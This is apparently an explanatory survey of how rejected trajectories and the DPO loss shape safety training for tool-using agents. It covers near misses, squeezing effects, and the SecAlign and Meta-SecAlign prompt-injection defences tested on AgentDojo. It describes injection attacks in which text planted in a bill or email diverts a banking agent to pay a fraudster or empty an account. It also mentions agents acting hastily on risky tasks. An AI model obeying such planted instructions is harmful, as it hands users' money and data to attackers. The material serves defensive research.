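# Rejected Trajectories in Agent Safety Training: Blatant Failures, Near Misses and the Agent's Own Errors

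## What a rejected trajectory is and where it comes from

A rejected trajectory is a record of an AI agent carrying out a task in an unwanted way. Developers pair it with a better run of the same task and train the agent so that the better run becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. An agent here is a language model that acts through tool calls over several steps. It might search an inbox or send a payment, get the result back as text, and then choose its next call. In safety training, the rejected run contains a harm or a broken rule. Developers can script an outrageous action, write a violation that looks almost right, or run the agent and keep its own mistakes. Because the agent learns from the contrast between the two runs, this choice may affect where it learns to draw the line between permitted and forbidden actions.

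Training an agent only on good runs gives it no direct signal about what to avoid. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents for simulated household tasks, points out that imitation raises the probability of the safe action, but the unsafe alternative never appears in the data.

### Trajectories and preference pairs

A trajectory consists of the task, the agent's messages and tool calls, and the tool results. *Agentic-DPO* (2026), which describes a method for learning from expert runs, writes it as a sequence of states and actions, $(s_1,u_1),\dots,(s_T,u_T)$. The state $s_t$ is everything the agent can see at step $t$: the system instruction, the conversation so far, the available tools and the earlier results. The action $u_t$ is what the agent decides to do at that step. A preference pair consists of a chosen and a rejected trajectory for the same task, or a chosen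 and a rejected action for the same state.

These pairs vary in length. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, pairs whole runs, from the instruction to the final answer. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, ends the rejected run right after the first turn in which the agent makes a forbidden call, so that the training signal is concentrated on that call. Lee and colleagues pair single actions. They roll the simulated environment back to the step that caused the violation and contrast two actions available there.

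Their reason is that two whole runs differ in many ways unrelated to safety. In one of their tasks, the agent must put a peach from the fridge on a dirty plate, and to do so safely it must wipe the plate first and close the fridge afterwards. A safe run and an unsafe run of this task pass through different situations, so comparing them adds up differences across all of those situations. A pair taken just before the agent places the peach differs only in whether the agent wipes the plate or places the peach next.

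### Blatant failures, near misses and the agent's own errors

Suppose a banking assistant has one written rule, an example from Yu: it may transfer money only to a recipient the account holder named. The user asks it to pay this month's electricity bill to Northfield Energy and says the bill is in the stored files. In the chosen run, the agent opens the bill, reads that the amount is £84, and pays Northfield Energy.

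A **blatant failure** is a rejected trajectory whose harm is plain from the final action alone, even to a reader who hasn't seen the conversation. For example, the agent sends the whole balance to a stranger's account.

A **near miss** is a rejected trajectory that resembles the correct one but breaks a rule in one decisive respect. Unlike an aviation near miss, in which no collision happens, this kind involves an actual violation, and what the agent misses is the correct behaviour. Suppose the bill contains a line asking for payment to "NF Collections", and the agent pays £84 to NF Collections. The tool and the amount match the chosen trajectory, but the payee's name appears only in a retrieved document, and the user never gave it. Without the conversation, nobody could tell this call from a proper one, because the fault lies in where the name came from.

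This use of "near miss" goes back to research on how a program can learn a concept. Winston's (1970) MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, used near misses alongside positive examples to teach a program concepts. The standard illustration is an arch of three blocks. Winston still used it in *Lecture 15* of a 2010 course, where the model of an arch evolves through examples and near misses. If an arrangement fails to be an arch in only one respect, the learner can infer that this respect matters. A random heap of blocks fails in so many respects that the learner can't tell which ones matter.

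A **policy-sampled error** is a rejected trajectory or action that the agent being trained produced itself. ("Policy" here is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training, not the written rules.) When run on the banking task, the agent might pay NF Collections, pay Northfield Energy twice, or empty the account. If it does everything right, that run yields no rejected trajectory.

So the labels answer different questions. "Blatant" and "near miss" describe how hard the error is to tell from correct behaviour, and "policy-sampled" describes who produced it. Its counterpart on the question of origin is the **scripted negative**, whose wrong action a designer, a template or another model chose. Every combination can occur:

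| | Blatant failure | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted negative | A designer writes a call that sends the whole balance to a stranger | A designer copies the chosen run and swaps in the payee from the bill |
| Policy-sampled error | The agent, when run, sends the whole balance to a stranger | The agent, when run, takes the payee from the bill |

An experiment that compares scripted blatant failures with the agent's own subtle ones changes both how obvious the failures are and where they come from, so researchers cannot tell from the result alone which change made the difference.

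Plaut ran 19 open-weight models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks in which another language model simulates the tools, and found that they typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering the information they needed to act correctly. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests with a hidden risk, such as freeing disk space, where the agent might delete important files. An agent's own errors of this kind are often closer to near misses than to blatant failures, though a hasty action can be blatant too.

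### Who chose the error and who wrote it

The wrong action and its wording can also come from different sources. A designer might decide that the agent must pay NF Collections, then let the agent write the message and the tool call, which produces a scripted error in the agent's own style. This matters because preference training adjusts the probability of text, and, as *Agentic-DPO* stresses, one decision can have several valid textual forms. A rejected trajectory written in a style unlike the agent's may differ from the chosen one in phrasing and formatting as well as in safety, and the agent can learn from any of these differences.

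In *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), a training method for models that handle images and text, the designers chose the types of error and other models wrote the rejected samples. The pipeline first draws an error type at random from a fixed list of five. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro then rewrites a correct tool trace and answer to contain that error, which produced 3,000 rejected samples. The developers fine-tuned another model on those samples to generate more, and the final training set held 18,654 pairs.

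In Lee and colleagues' method, the agent writes both the rejected and the chosen action. The rejected action is an unsafe one it produced. To get a safe action for the same step, a critic model, GPT-4o, gives the agent brief corrective feedback, and the agent samples again. The feedback is deleted before training so that both actions are paired with the same input.

Rejected trajectories can also come from other models' runs. Plaut collected 3,888 trajectories by running 27 models once on each of the 144 tasks, and trained four models on pairs drawn from this pool. Three of the four were among the 27, so a small part of the data for each of those three came from its own runs and the rest came from other models. The other models' errors count as scripted negatives for the agent in training because another model chose the wrong action, even though nobody wrote the errors in advance. Du, Zhao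 and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents*, sort training trajectories in general by similar sources: human experts, stronger models, the agent's own exploration of the environment, and several agents working together.

Errors can be the agent's own to different degrees, depending on which version of the agent made them. Researchers call a sample on-policy when it comes from the current version. Yu sampled Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, four times per training case, collected its violations, and trained on that fixed set. As training changes the weights, the stored errors become those of an earlier version, and the current agent may no longer make them.

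### The DPO loss

The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older method first trains a separate reward model on human comparisons and then trains the language model to earn high reward without drifting far from its starting point. DPO does both in one step by minimizing

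$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].
$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the input: the task with its tool descriptions, or, for a single-step pair, everything the agent has seen up to that step.
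- $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and the rejected text ("winning" and "losing").
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the agent, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to the text $y$. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it out, this is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, the word fragments that make up the text, each given those before it.
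- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the agent, usually from the start of this training stage.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the agent to the reference model. Plaut gives 0.1 as the usual default; a lower value allows more deviation.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs.

The formula follows from the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that someone prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between the answers' rewards. Rafailov and colleagues showed that if an agent maximizes reward under a penalty for diverging from the reference model, the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the input. Both texts in a pair share the input, so that term cancels and leaves the bracket above.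 Minimizing the loss therefore raises the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected one.

The formula has no term for how bad the rejected run was or who produced it. It treats a designer's script and the agent's own mistake alike, as a string of tokens with a probability. Severity and origin can affect training only through the text itself and the developer's decision to include the pair. In the standard recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model generates both texts and people label which is better. Rejected text therefore originally came from the agent's own output, and scripted negatives depart from that practice. For texts from other sources, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fitting the reference model to the chosen texts, to reduce the mismatch between the model and the source of the texts.

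### Labelled gap, model margin and DPO margin

Papers on preference training use the "gap" or "margin" of a pair to mean at least three different quantities. The **labelled gap** is how much safer a judge or a rule rates the chosen trajectory than the rejected one. Plaut has language models score each run's safety from 0 to 3 and keeps a safety pair only if the scores differ by at least 2. The **model margin** is the agent's log-probability of the chosen text minus that of the rejected text, $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, so it is positive when the agent currently finds the chosen text more likely. The **DPO margin** is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the agent's model margin and the reference model's.

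With invented numbers for the banking assistant, partway through training with $\beta=0.1$, the three come apart:

| | Pair with the near miss | Pair with the blatant failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score, chosen / rejected | 3 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| Log-probability under the reference model, chosen / rejected | −42 / −33 | −42 / −70 |
| Log-probability under the agent now, chosen / rejected | −40 / −36 | −40 / −73 |
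| **Labelled gap** | 2 | 3 |
| **Model margin now** | −4 | 33 |
| **DPO margin** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model margin has risen from −9 to −4 for the near miss and from 28 to 33 for the blatant failure. Both have risen by 5, and a tenth of that gives each pair a DPO margin of 0.5. Both pairs therefore have the same loss, about 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when the agent and the reference model are identical and every DPO margin is zero. But the agent still gives the near-miss text about 55 times the probability of the chosen one ($e^4\approx 55$), while it was already very unlikely to empty the account before training. A rising DPO margin therefore shows that training has moved the agent in the intended direction, but doesn't show whether the agent now gives the safe text the higher probability.

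A positive model margin doesn't determine how the agent will behave, because it compares only two particular texts and the agent can pay NF Collections using many other wordings. The basic loss doesn't include the labelled gap, although some variants weight pairs by it.

### Prompt injection and AgentDojo

Much of the experimental work on agent safety training concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in data the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert the agent from the user's task. Language models receive both instructions and data as text and have no formal way to separate them. The standard test is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated applications with working tools for office work, messaging in Slack, travel booking and banking.

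Each test case combines a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. In banking, the user may ask the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker plants text instructing it to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The agent works through the task with its tools, and fixed programs then inspect the final state of the accounts and mailboxes. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 test cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number of test cases above 900. The benchmark remains in wide use, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it.

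The main security figure is the **attack success rate**, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is reached. It differs from the share of runs that break a written rule. An agent that follows the line about NF Collections breaks the bank's rule even if the line is an honest note from the supplier, but the payment is a successful attack only if a fraudster planted the line. AgentDojo has no written rules, so Yu wrote a page of them for each of the three areas he used and measured both rates. Before any safety training, Qwen3-8B broke a rule in 37.2% of attacked runs on the held-out tasks, while the attacker succeeded in 12.4%. An attack can also succeed without a forbidden call. For example, one of the travel goals requires only that certain text appear in the agent's answer.

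Whether a run is a near miss depends on the rule. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to pay a bill given only its file name, so the agent correctly takes the payee from the file. The same act is a violation under the rule that the account holder must name the recipient. Yu found this kind of conflict in the training data, where 26 of 71 forbidden calls in otherwise successful runs were actions that the user's task had requested but the rule-checking program refused.

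## What the training loss does with a rejected trajectory

The DPO loss does not depend on how harmful a trajectory is, so any difference between training on a blatant failure and training on a near miss must come from how each one changes the agent's weights. Training changes the weights by gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

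### The gradient of the DPO loss

For one preference pair, write $m$ for the DPO margin, so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Training never changes the reference model, so its two log-probabilities are constants, and only the agent's own log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of $m$. By the chain rule,

$$
\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].
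$$

A descent step on this gradient pushes toward a higher log-probability for the chosen text and a lower one for the rejected text. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when trained with a version of the method that lacked this weight.

At the first training step, every DPO margin is zero, so every pair has a weight of $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, whether the rejected run empties the account or pays £84 to the wrong payee. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, to 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.12 at a margin of 2. Some DPO variants change how the weight shrinks.

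A small margin means only that the agent separates the chosen text from the rejected one about as well as the reference model did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) incorrectly describes it as a sign that the model can't distinguish the two. In the invented banking figures, the untrained agent already gave the correct payment $e^{28}$ times the probability of the blatant failure, yet that pair still starts with a weight of one half.

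Pairs begin to differ once the weights move. After one small step of size $\eta$ on a single pair, the margin grows by approximately

$$
\Delta m\approx\eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)\,\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\rVert^2 .
$$

The squared length at the end measures how much the gradients from the two texts differ. If the texts are nearly identical, their gradients mostly cancel, so the margin grows slowly and the pair keeps a weight near one half for longer. If the rejected text is very unlike the chosen one, the margin usually grows quickly, and the pair then has little further influence.

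### One decision with three actions

The other difference is where the probability goes. Suppose at one step the agent has only three possible actions: a safe one with probability 0.60, a near miss with 0.39, and a blatant failure with 0.01. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Assume for now that training can change each logit independently, and let $\beta=0.1$.

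| Change to the logits | Safe | Near miss | Blatant | Loss on the trained pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.693 |
| Blatant −2 | 0.605 | 0.393 | 0.001 | 0.598 |
| Near miss −2 | 0.905 | 0.080 | 0.015 | 0.598 |
| Safe +1, blatant −1 | 0.806 | 0.193 | 0.002 | 0.598 |
| Safe +1, near miss −1 | 0.914 | 0.080 | 0.006 | 0.598 |

Every change widens the difference between the safe logit and the rejected one by 2. The DPO margin therefore rises to 0.2 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598, whichever action the pair rejects. But lowering only the blatant action's logit reduces the total probability of a violation from 0.400 to 0.395, because that action already had almost no probability. Lowering only the near miss's logit reduces the total to 0.095.

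Suppressing the near miss also raises the probability of the blatant action from 0.010 to 0.015, because the lost probability is split between the other two actions in proportion to their existing probabilities. So training an agent only against near misses can make blatant failures slightly more likely. This depends on the update mainly lowering the rejected action's logit. If the logits are independent, the DPO gradient raises the safe logit as fast as it lowers the rejected one, which gives the last two rows of the table. The safe action then takes probability from both alternatives, and the probability of the blatant action drops to 0.006 even though the pair rejected the near miss.

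In this calculation, the usefulness of a rejected trajectory depends on how often the agent makes the error, not on how harmful the error is. If an agent emptied accounts 39% of the time and picked the wrong payee 1% of the time, the two columns would swap, and the blatant failure would be more useful to reject.

The example leaves out shared parameters. A real agent computes all its logits from the same weights, so training on one action also changes the probabilities of others. Training against emptying the account might make every unauthorized transfer less likely, including the near miss, or it might make the agent reluctant to transfer money at all. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe this effect with a similarity measure, the product of the model's gradients on two texts. The larger it is, the more an update on one text changes the probability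 of the other. When they ran DPO on chat answers, rephrasings of the rejected answers lost probability faster than rephrasings of the chosen ones, although neither set of rephrasings appeared in training.

A model's measure of similarity may differ from a person's. In experiments with ordinary fine-tuning, Ren and Sutherland found that the model treated all answers written by ChatGPT as very similar, however different their meaning. If that carries over to agents, what an agent learns from rejected trajectories written by another model could generalize to text in the same style rather than to actions with the same fault.

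### The squeezing effect

Even without shared parameters, pushing down one output changes the logits of the others. Under softmax, a gradient step of size $s$ against the log-probability of an output with probability $p_l$ lowers that output's logit by $s(1-p_l)$ and raises the logit of every other output $i$ by $s\,p_i$. The most likely of these other outputs gets the largest rise. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the same proportionality for negative updates in reinforcement learning.

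Ren and Sutherland call the result the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a single softmax decision, the rejected output loses probability and the most likely of the remaining outputs gains it. Other likely outputs also tend to gain and unlikely ones tend to lose, but this is not guaranteed. The effect is stronger when the distribution has a sharp peak and when the rejected output was already improbable.

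Suppose the agent chooses the near miss with probability 0.60, the safe action with probability 0.39 and the blatant failure with probability 0.01. A push of size 2 against the blatant failure alone adds 1.20 to the near miss's logit and 0.78 to the safe action's, and subtracts 1.98 from the blatant failure's. The near miss rises to 0.70 and the safe action falls to 0.30. Nearly all of the near miss's gain comes from the safe action because the blatant failure's probability was only 0.01 to begin with, which is why squeezing is worse when the push targets an improbable action.

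*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, links the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", pairs whose loss is already small but whose rejected text still produces a disproportionately large gradient. Scripted blatant failures will often be easy negatives, and a near miss written in a style the agent would never use can be one too.

#### Evidence from chat models

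Ren and Sutherland trained open research models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs of chat answers and tracked the probabilities of many related texts. During DPO, none of the answers they tracked gained probability, not even the chosen ones. They then took the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer and joined these tokens into a string to find where the probability had gone. The string's log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. Such a string need not be a good or even fluent answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability on the most likely tokens may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

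The loss allows this because it depends only on how the chosen text's probability changes relative to the rejected text's. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can make the loss arbitrarily low by driving the rejected probability toward zero, whatever happens to the chosen text. In the paper's example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. If training halves the chosen probability to 0.2 and cuts the rejected one to 0.01, the loss at $\beta=0.1$ still falls, from 0.693 to 0.616. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen text's probability, which pairs of very similar texts can also cause.

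Cho and colleagues also warn that the slope of the loss with respect to the rejected probability grows without limit as that probability nears zero. This is correct, but training adjusts the weights, which in turn change the logits. The slope with respect to a rejected token's own logit never exceeds $\beta$, so an improbable rejected text produces a persistent push that stays bounded.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026) reproduced the pattern in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, where they ran DPO on a 410-million-parameter model with human preference data about dialogue. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected answers fell by 26.35, while the log-probability of the model's most likely tokens rose by 5.85. The gap between chosen and rejected answers widened by 14.45, which on its own would look like success.

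They then added a gate that weakens the rejected term once the average token probability of the rejected text falls below about 0.1. With the gate, the chosen answers gained 1.17 instead of losing 11.90, and the gap widened less, by 8.48. Weakening the rejected term directly gives better evidence of its effect than watching probabilities drift, but the test is confounded because the gate also slows the growth of the margin, which keeps the pair's weight higher and strengthens the pull toward the chosen answer. Cal-DPO, a variant that steers the reward toward a fixed target, produced a similar gain of 1.03 without a gate.

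The two groups got different results from another remedy. Ren and Sutherland first fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of the standard recipe in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. When Mouiche and Bahi tried this, the chosen answers still became less probable, falling by 12.20, which was no better than with plain DPO, although unrelated answers fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55. These results don't strictly conflict, because one group measured judged quality and the other measured the probability of particular answers. The remedy also has a drawback for safety training, since its first step trains the agent to imitate the violation.

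#### Whether squeezing survives in a pair

DPO always combines the push against the rejected text with a pull toward the chosen one. For a single decision, the pull lowers the logit of every other output $i$ by $s\,p_i$, and the push raises it by the same amount. The net change is $+s$ on the chosen output, $-s$ on the rejected one and zero elsewhere. Ren derives this result in a later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), and acknowledges that it contradicts the experiments, in which squeezing persists. Ren credits Razin and colleagues with the objection that an analysis of one step can't capture a whole training run.

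According to Ren, the cancellation requires the same preceding text on both sides, so it is exact up to and including the first token where the two texts differ. After that token, the model predicts from different contexts in the two texts, so the pushes and pulls no longer match and squeezing can build up along the rest of the sequence. Ren tested this on a toy model with a 16-token vocabulary and random sequences. Training only toward sequences made the model's predictions flatter, while adding an equal push against other sequences made them more sharply peaked.

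Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, question how much a single update can explain. They took a fully trained DPO model's answers, went back through its saved checkpoints, and measured whether the push away from the rejected texts alone would have made those answers more or less likely. On prompts like the training ones, the pull toward the chosen texts was the main influence on how likely the final answers became, and the push had no clear effect. On related prompts from another dataset, the push would have made the final answers less likely early in training and more likely later.

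The squeezing effect has been proved for a single update to one softmax decision, and in several experiments chosen answers lost probability in the way it predicts. Researchers still dispute whether it explains a complete DPO run. All of these language-model experiments used preference data in which the model writes an answer without calling tools, and most of the models had fewer than 3 billion parameters.

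### From one action to a trajectory

An agent's trajectory mixes text the agent wrote with text its tools returned. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes it as $o_0,a_0,o_1,a_1,\dots,o_T,a_T$, where $o_0$ is the task, each $a_t$ is something the agent writes and each later $o_t$ is what the environment sends back. With $h_t$ for everything up to the agent's turn $t$, the log-probability of the trajectory for a given task is

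$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log P_{\mathrm{env}}(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t).
$$

The environment's behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's weights. The second sum is therefore the same for the agent and the reference model, and it cancels when DPO compares them. What remains is a sum over the tokens the agent wrote:

$$
m=\beta\left[\sum_{k\in A_w}\delta_k-\sum_{k\in A_l}\delta_k\right],
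\qquad
\delta_k=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token }k\mid\text{everything before it})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{token }k\mid\text{everything before it})}.
$$

Here $A_w$ and $A_l$ are the positions of the agent's own tokens in the chosen and rejected trajectories.

#### Masking tool results

In the training software, a trajectory is one long string, and the language model computes a probability for every token in it, including the tool results. Developers have to use a mask to exclude the tool results from the loss. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes such a mask for reinforcement learning and warns that without it, the loss would penalize the model for its predictions of the environment's output, and the gradient would spike whenever the environment returned something unexpected.

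The same reasoning applies to DPO. Without a mask, the banking assistant would also learn to predict the contents of the bill or the wording of an error message. Masked tool results still affect the loss, because the probability of each of the agent's later tokens depends on them.

#### Shared beginnings

Suppose the chosen and rejected runs both start by opening the bill with the same call and getting the same file back. The terms $\delta_k$ for that call are equal in both runs, so they cancel in the margin and its gradient. They cancel exactly only if the two beginnings match token for token, including tool results. If one run opens with a different remark, or the tool returns a different timestamp, every later token has a different context and its terms cancel only approximately. Runs that make the same decision can still differ in their tokens. *Agentic-DPO* gives the example of the same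 tool call written as a line of text and as a JSON list.

Pairs of single actions avoid the problem because the whole history goes into the shared input $x$. When the two trajectories in a longer pair share a beginning, it cancels out of the loss, but its probability can still change because the same weights produce the beginning and the rest. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses pairs that differ only in their last token and shows that a longer shared beginning makes the probabilities of the two full texts more likely to rise or fall together.

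#### Where the push lands

All tokens of a pair share the weight $\sigma(-m)$, but the gradient on a rejected token's own logit is also proportional to one minus the token's probability. A token the agent considers 99% certain therefore gets about a hundredth of the gradient that a token it considers 1% likely gets. In the near miss, the two payments first differ at the payee's name. Once the agent has written "NF", the rest of "NF Collections" is almost certain, so most of the gradient falls on the point where the agent picks the payee.

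When a rejected trajectory is a scripted blatant failure in an unfamiliar style, many of its tokens are improbable, so the push to make it less likely is spread over its phrasing and formatting as well as the harmful action. The margin between the chosen and rejected trajectories may then grow large partly because the agent has learned to avoid the style.

#### Length

Because the margin is a sum, longer trajectories can move it further. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every agent-written token in the rejected text by 0.01 and leaves the chosen text alone. That reduces each token's probability by about 1%, too little to change behaviour at any one decision. The effect on the loss depends on how many tokens there are:

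| Agent-written tokens in the rejected text | Fall in log-probability | DPO margin at $\beta=0.1$ | Loss | Weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |

The longer pair has lost most of its weight, although the agent is almost as likely as before to pay the wrong recipient. Yu ends the rejected run at the forbidden call, and Lee and colleagues use single-action pairs. Both choices make the decisive tokens a larger share of the sum.

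## Scripted harmful actions as rejected trajectories

Developers who script a rejected trajectory decide what the agent will do wrong before training begins. They have three main ways of doing it:

| Recipe | What goes in | What comes out | What settles the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacker goal | A task, its data, and a command the user never gave | A response that carries out the command | The response obeys a planted command, so it is wrong by construction |
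| Template | A correct tool call and a rule for corrupting it | The same call with one part changed | The rule guarantees the fault |
| Instructed model | A correct run and a description of an error | A rewritten run that should contain the error | The instruction to the model, or a later check of its output |

For the banking assistant, developers could plant an instruction in the electricity bill to empty the account, and reject the transfer that obeys it. They could also have a program replace "Northfield Energy" with another name, or ask a second model to rewrite the correct run so that the agent never opens the bill. Nobody has to judge the results of the first two methods, but someone should check the rewritten run, because the second model may leave out the intended error or add others.

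### SecAlign's unrelated commands

SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, relies on a planted command. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, build their pairs from a public collection of instructions and answers:

1. Take an example that has an instruction, some data and an answer. In their illustration, the instruction asks for a Python function and the data describes the task, which is to determine whether a number is prime.
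2. Draw another example at random, such as the question "Do dinosaurs exist?", and add it to the end of the data.
3. Use the Python code as the chosen response and the answer about dinosaurs as the rejected one.

In a tenth of the examples, a fake answer to the original task comes before the planted question to make the task look finished. The procedure only joins strings together, so it needs no human labeller. The rejected answer is not a blatant failure in the strict sense, because it is harmless in itself and would look fine to a reader who hadn't seen the task, but anyone who knows the task can see the mistake at once.

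An earlier defence, StruQ, trained models only on the correct answer. Chen and colleagues argue that this works for a classifier, where raising the probability of one label lowers that of the few others. A language model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has $V^L$ possible outputs of length $L$, so making one answer more likely may barely lower the probability of a particular wrong one. On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the rejected answers to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300.

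The difference also showed in the models' behaviour. The strongest attacks tested, which optimize the injected text against the model, succeeded against an undefended Mistral-7B-Instruct in 89% of cases, compared with 27% with StruQ and 1% with SecAlign. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 97%, 45% and 8%. This is direct evidence that adding a rejected response can help, but the models were answering single prompts and had no tools to call.

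### What Meta-SecAlign changed

The recipe made a larger model much worse at agent tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, the same group (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed with no attack present fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. On WASP, a test of web navigation, completion fell from 62.2% to 45.9%.

One cause was that SecAlign always puts the planted command at the end of the data, so a model can learn to ignore whatever instruction comes last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after the instructions in the system message. When a user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, a model trained this way returned an empty answer. Meta-SecAlign puts the command at the beginning of the data in 45% of examples and at the end in another 45%. The remaining 10% contain the fake answer,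 which has to come at the end.

Meta-SecAlign also changes who writes the responses. SecAlign took both the chosen and the rejected response from the dataset, where text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, had written them. In Meta-SecAlign, the undefended model writes both. It produces the chosen response by answering the user's task with the injection removed, and the rejected response by answering the planted command on its own. The rejected response is still scripted, because the designers choose the wrong action and the model supplies only the wording. The method doesn't test whether the model would obey the command in context.

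Chen and colleagues tested both changes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. InjecAgent is another test of agents with tools, and SEP tests ordinary instruction following.

| | Undefended | Own responses, command at end | Own responses, position varied | text-davinci-003 responses, position varied | GPT-5 responses, position varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% | 15.5% | 57.7% |
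| WASP tasks completed | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% | 0% | 7.7% |
| InjecAgent attack success | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 28.5% |
| SEP attack success | 99.7% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 36.2% |

Varying the position raised AgentDojo completion by 69 points with almost no loss of security. The 0% attack success before the change was probably due partly to the empty answers, since an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked.

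Although GPT-5 is a much stronger model than Llama, its responses gave worse protection than Llama's own. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch in style, because part of the training then goes into imitating another model's writing. Another possible reason is that Llama would rarely phrase things as GPT-5 does, so making GPT-5's rejected responses less likely may have little effect on the responses Llama itself would write when obeying an injection. Neither explanation accounts for the responses from text-davinci-003, which are also foreign to Llama but gave low attack success, with a large loss of usefulness. The experiment also replaced the chosen and rejected responses together, so it can't show which mattered.

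The 84.5% score is also unusual because it exceeds the undefended model's. Judging from the logs, the rise is linked to the disappearance of two faults: failing to produce a usable tool call and repeating calls in a loop. On three other models, with 4 to 109 billion parameters, Meta-SecAlign lowered AgentDojo completion by 1.0 to 2.1 points. It still improved security on all three, most on Qwen3.6-27B, where attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

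### Corrupted traces and invented tools

The virtual "tools" in *SaFeR-ToolKit*, the training method for models that handle images and text, are reasoning steps that the model writes out, such as checking what an image shows or predicting harm. They do not act on the world. The rejected traces contain two broad kinds of error. In a selection error, the trace omits a necessary tool or uses an unsuitable one. In an execution error, the tool's output contradicts earlier steps, breaks the line of reasoning or leads to an unsafe or poor answer.

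DPO on the 18,654 pairs produced moderate gains over fine-tuning on good traces alone. Across five benchmarks, the share of answers that a judge model gave the top mark for safety rose from 65.9% to 70.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 73.2% to 77.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Helpfulness rose more, by 7.6 and 11.6 points, so the models didn't become safer simply by refusing. But the DPO stage also introduced thousands of new chosen traces, and the experiment didn't include a model trained on those without the rejected ones.

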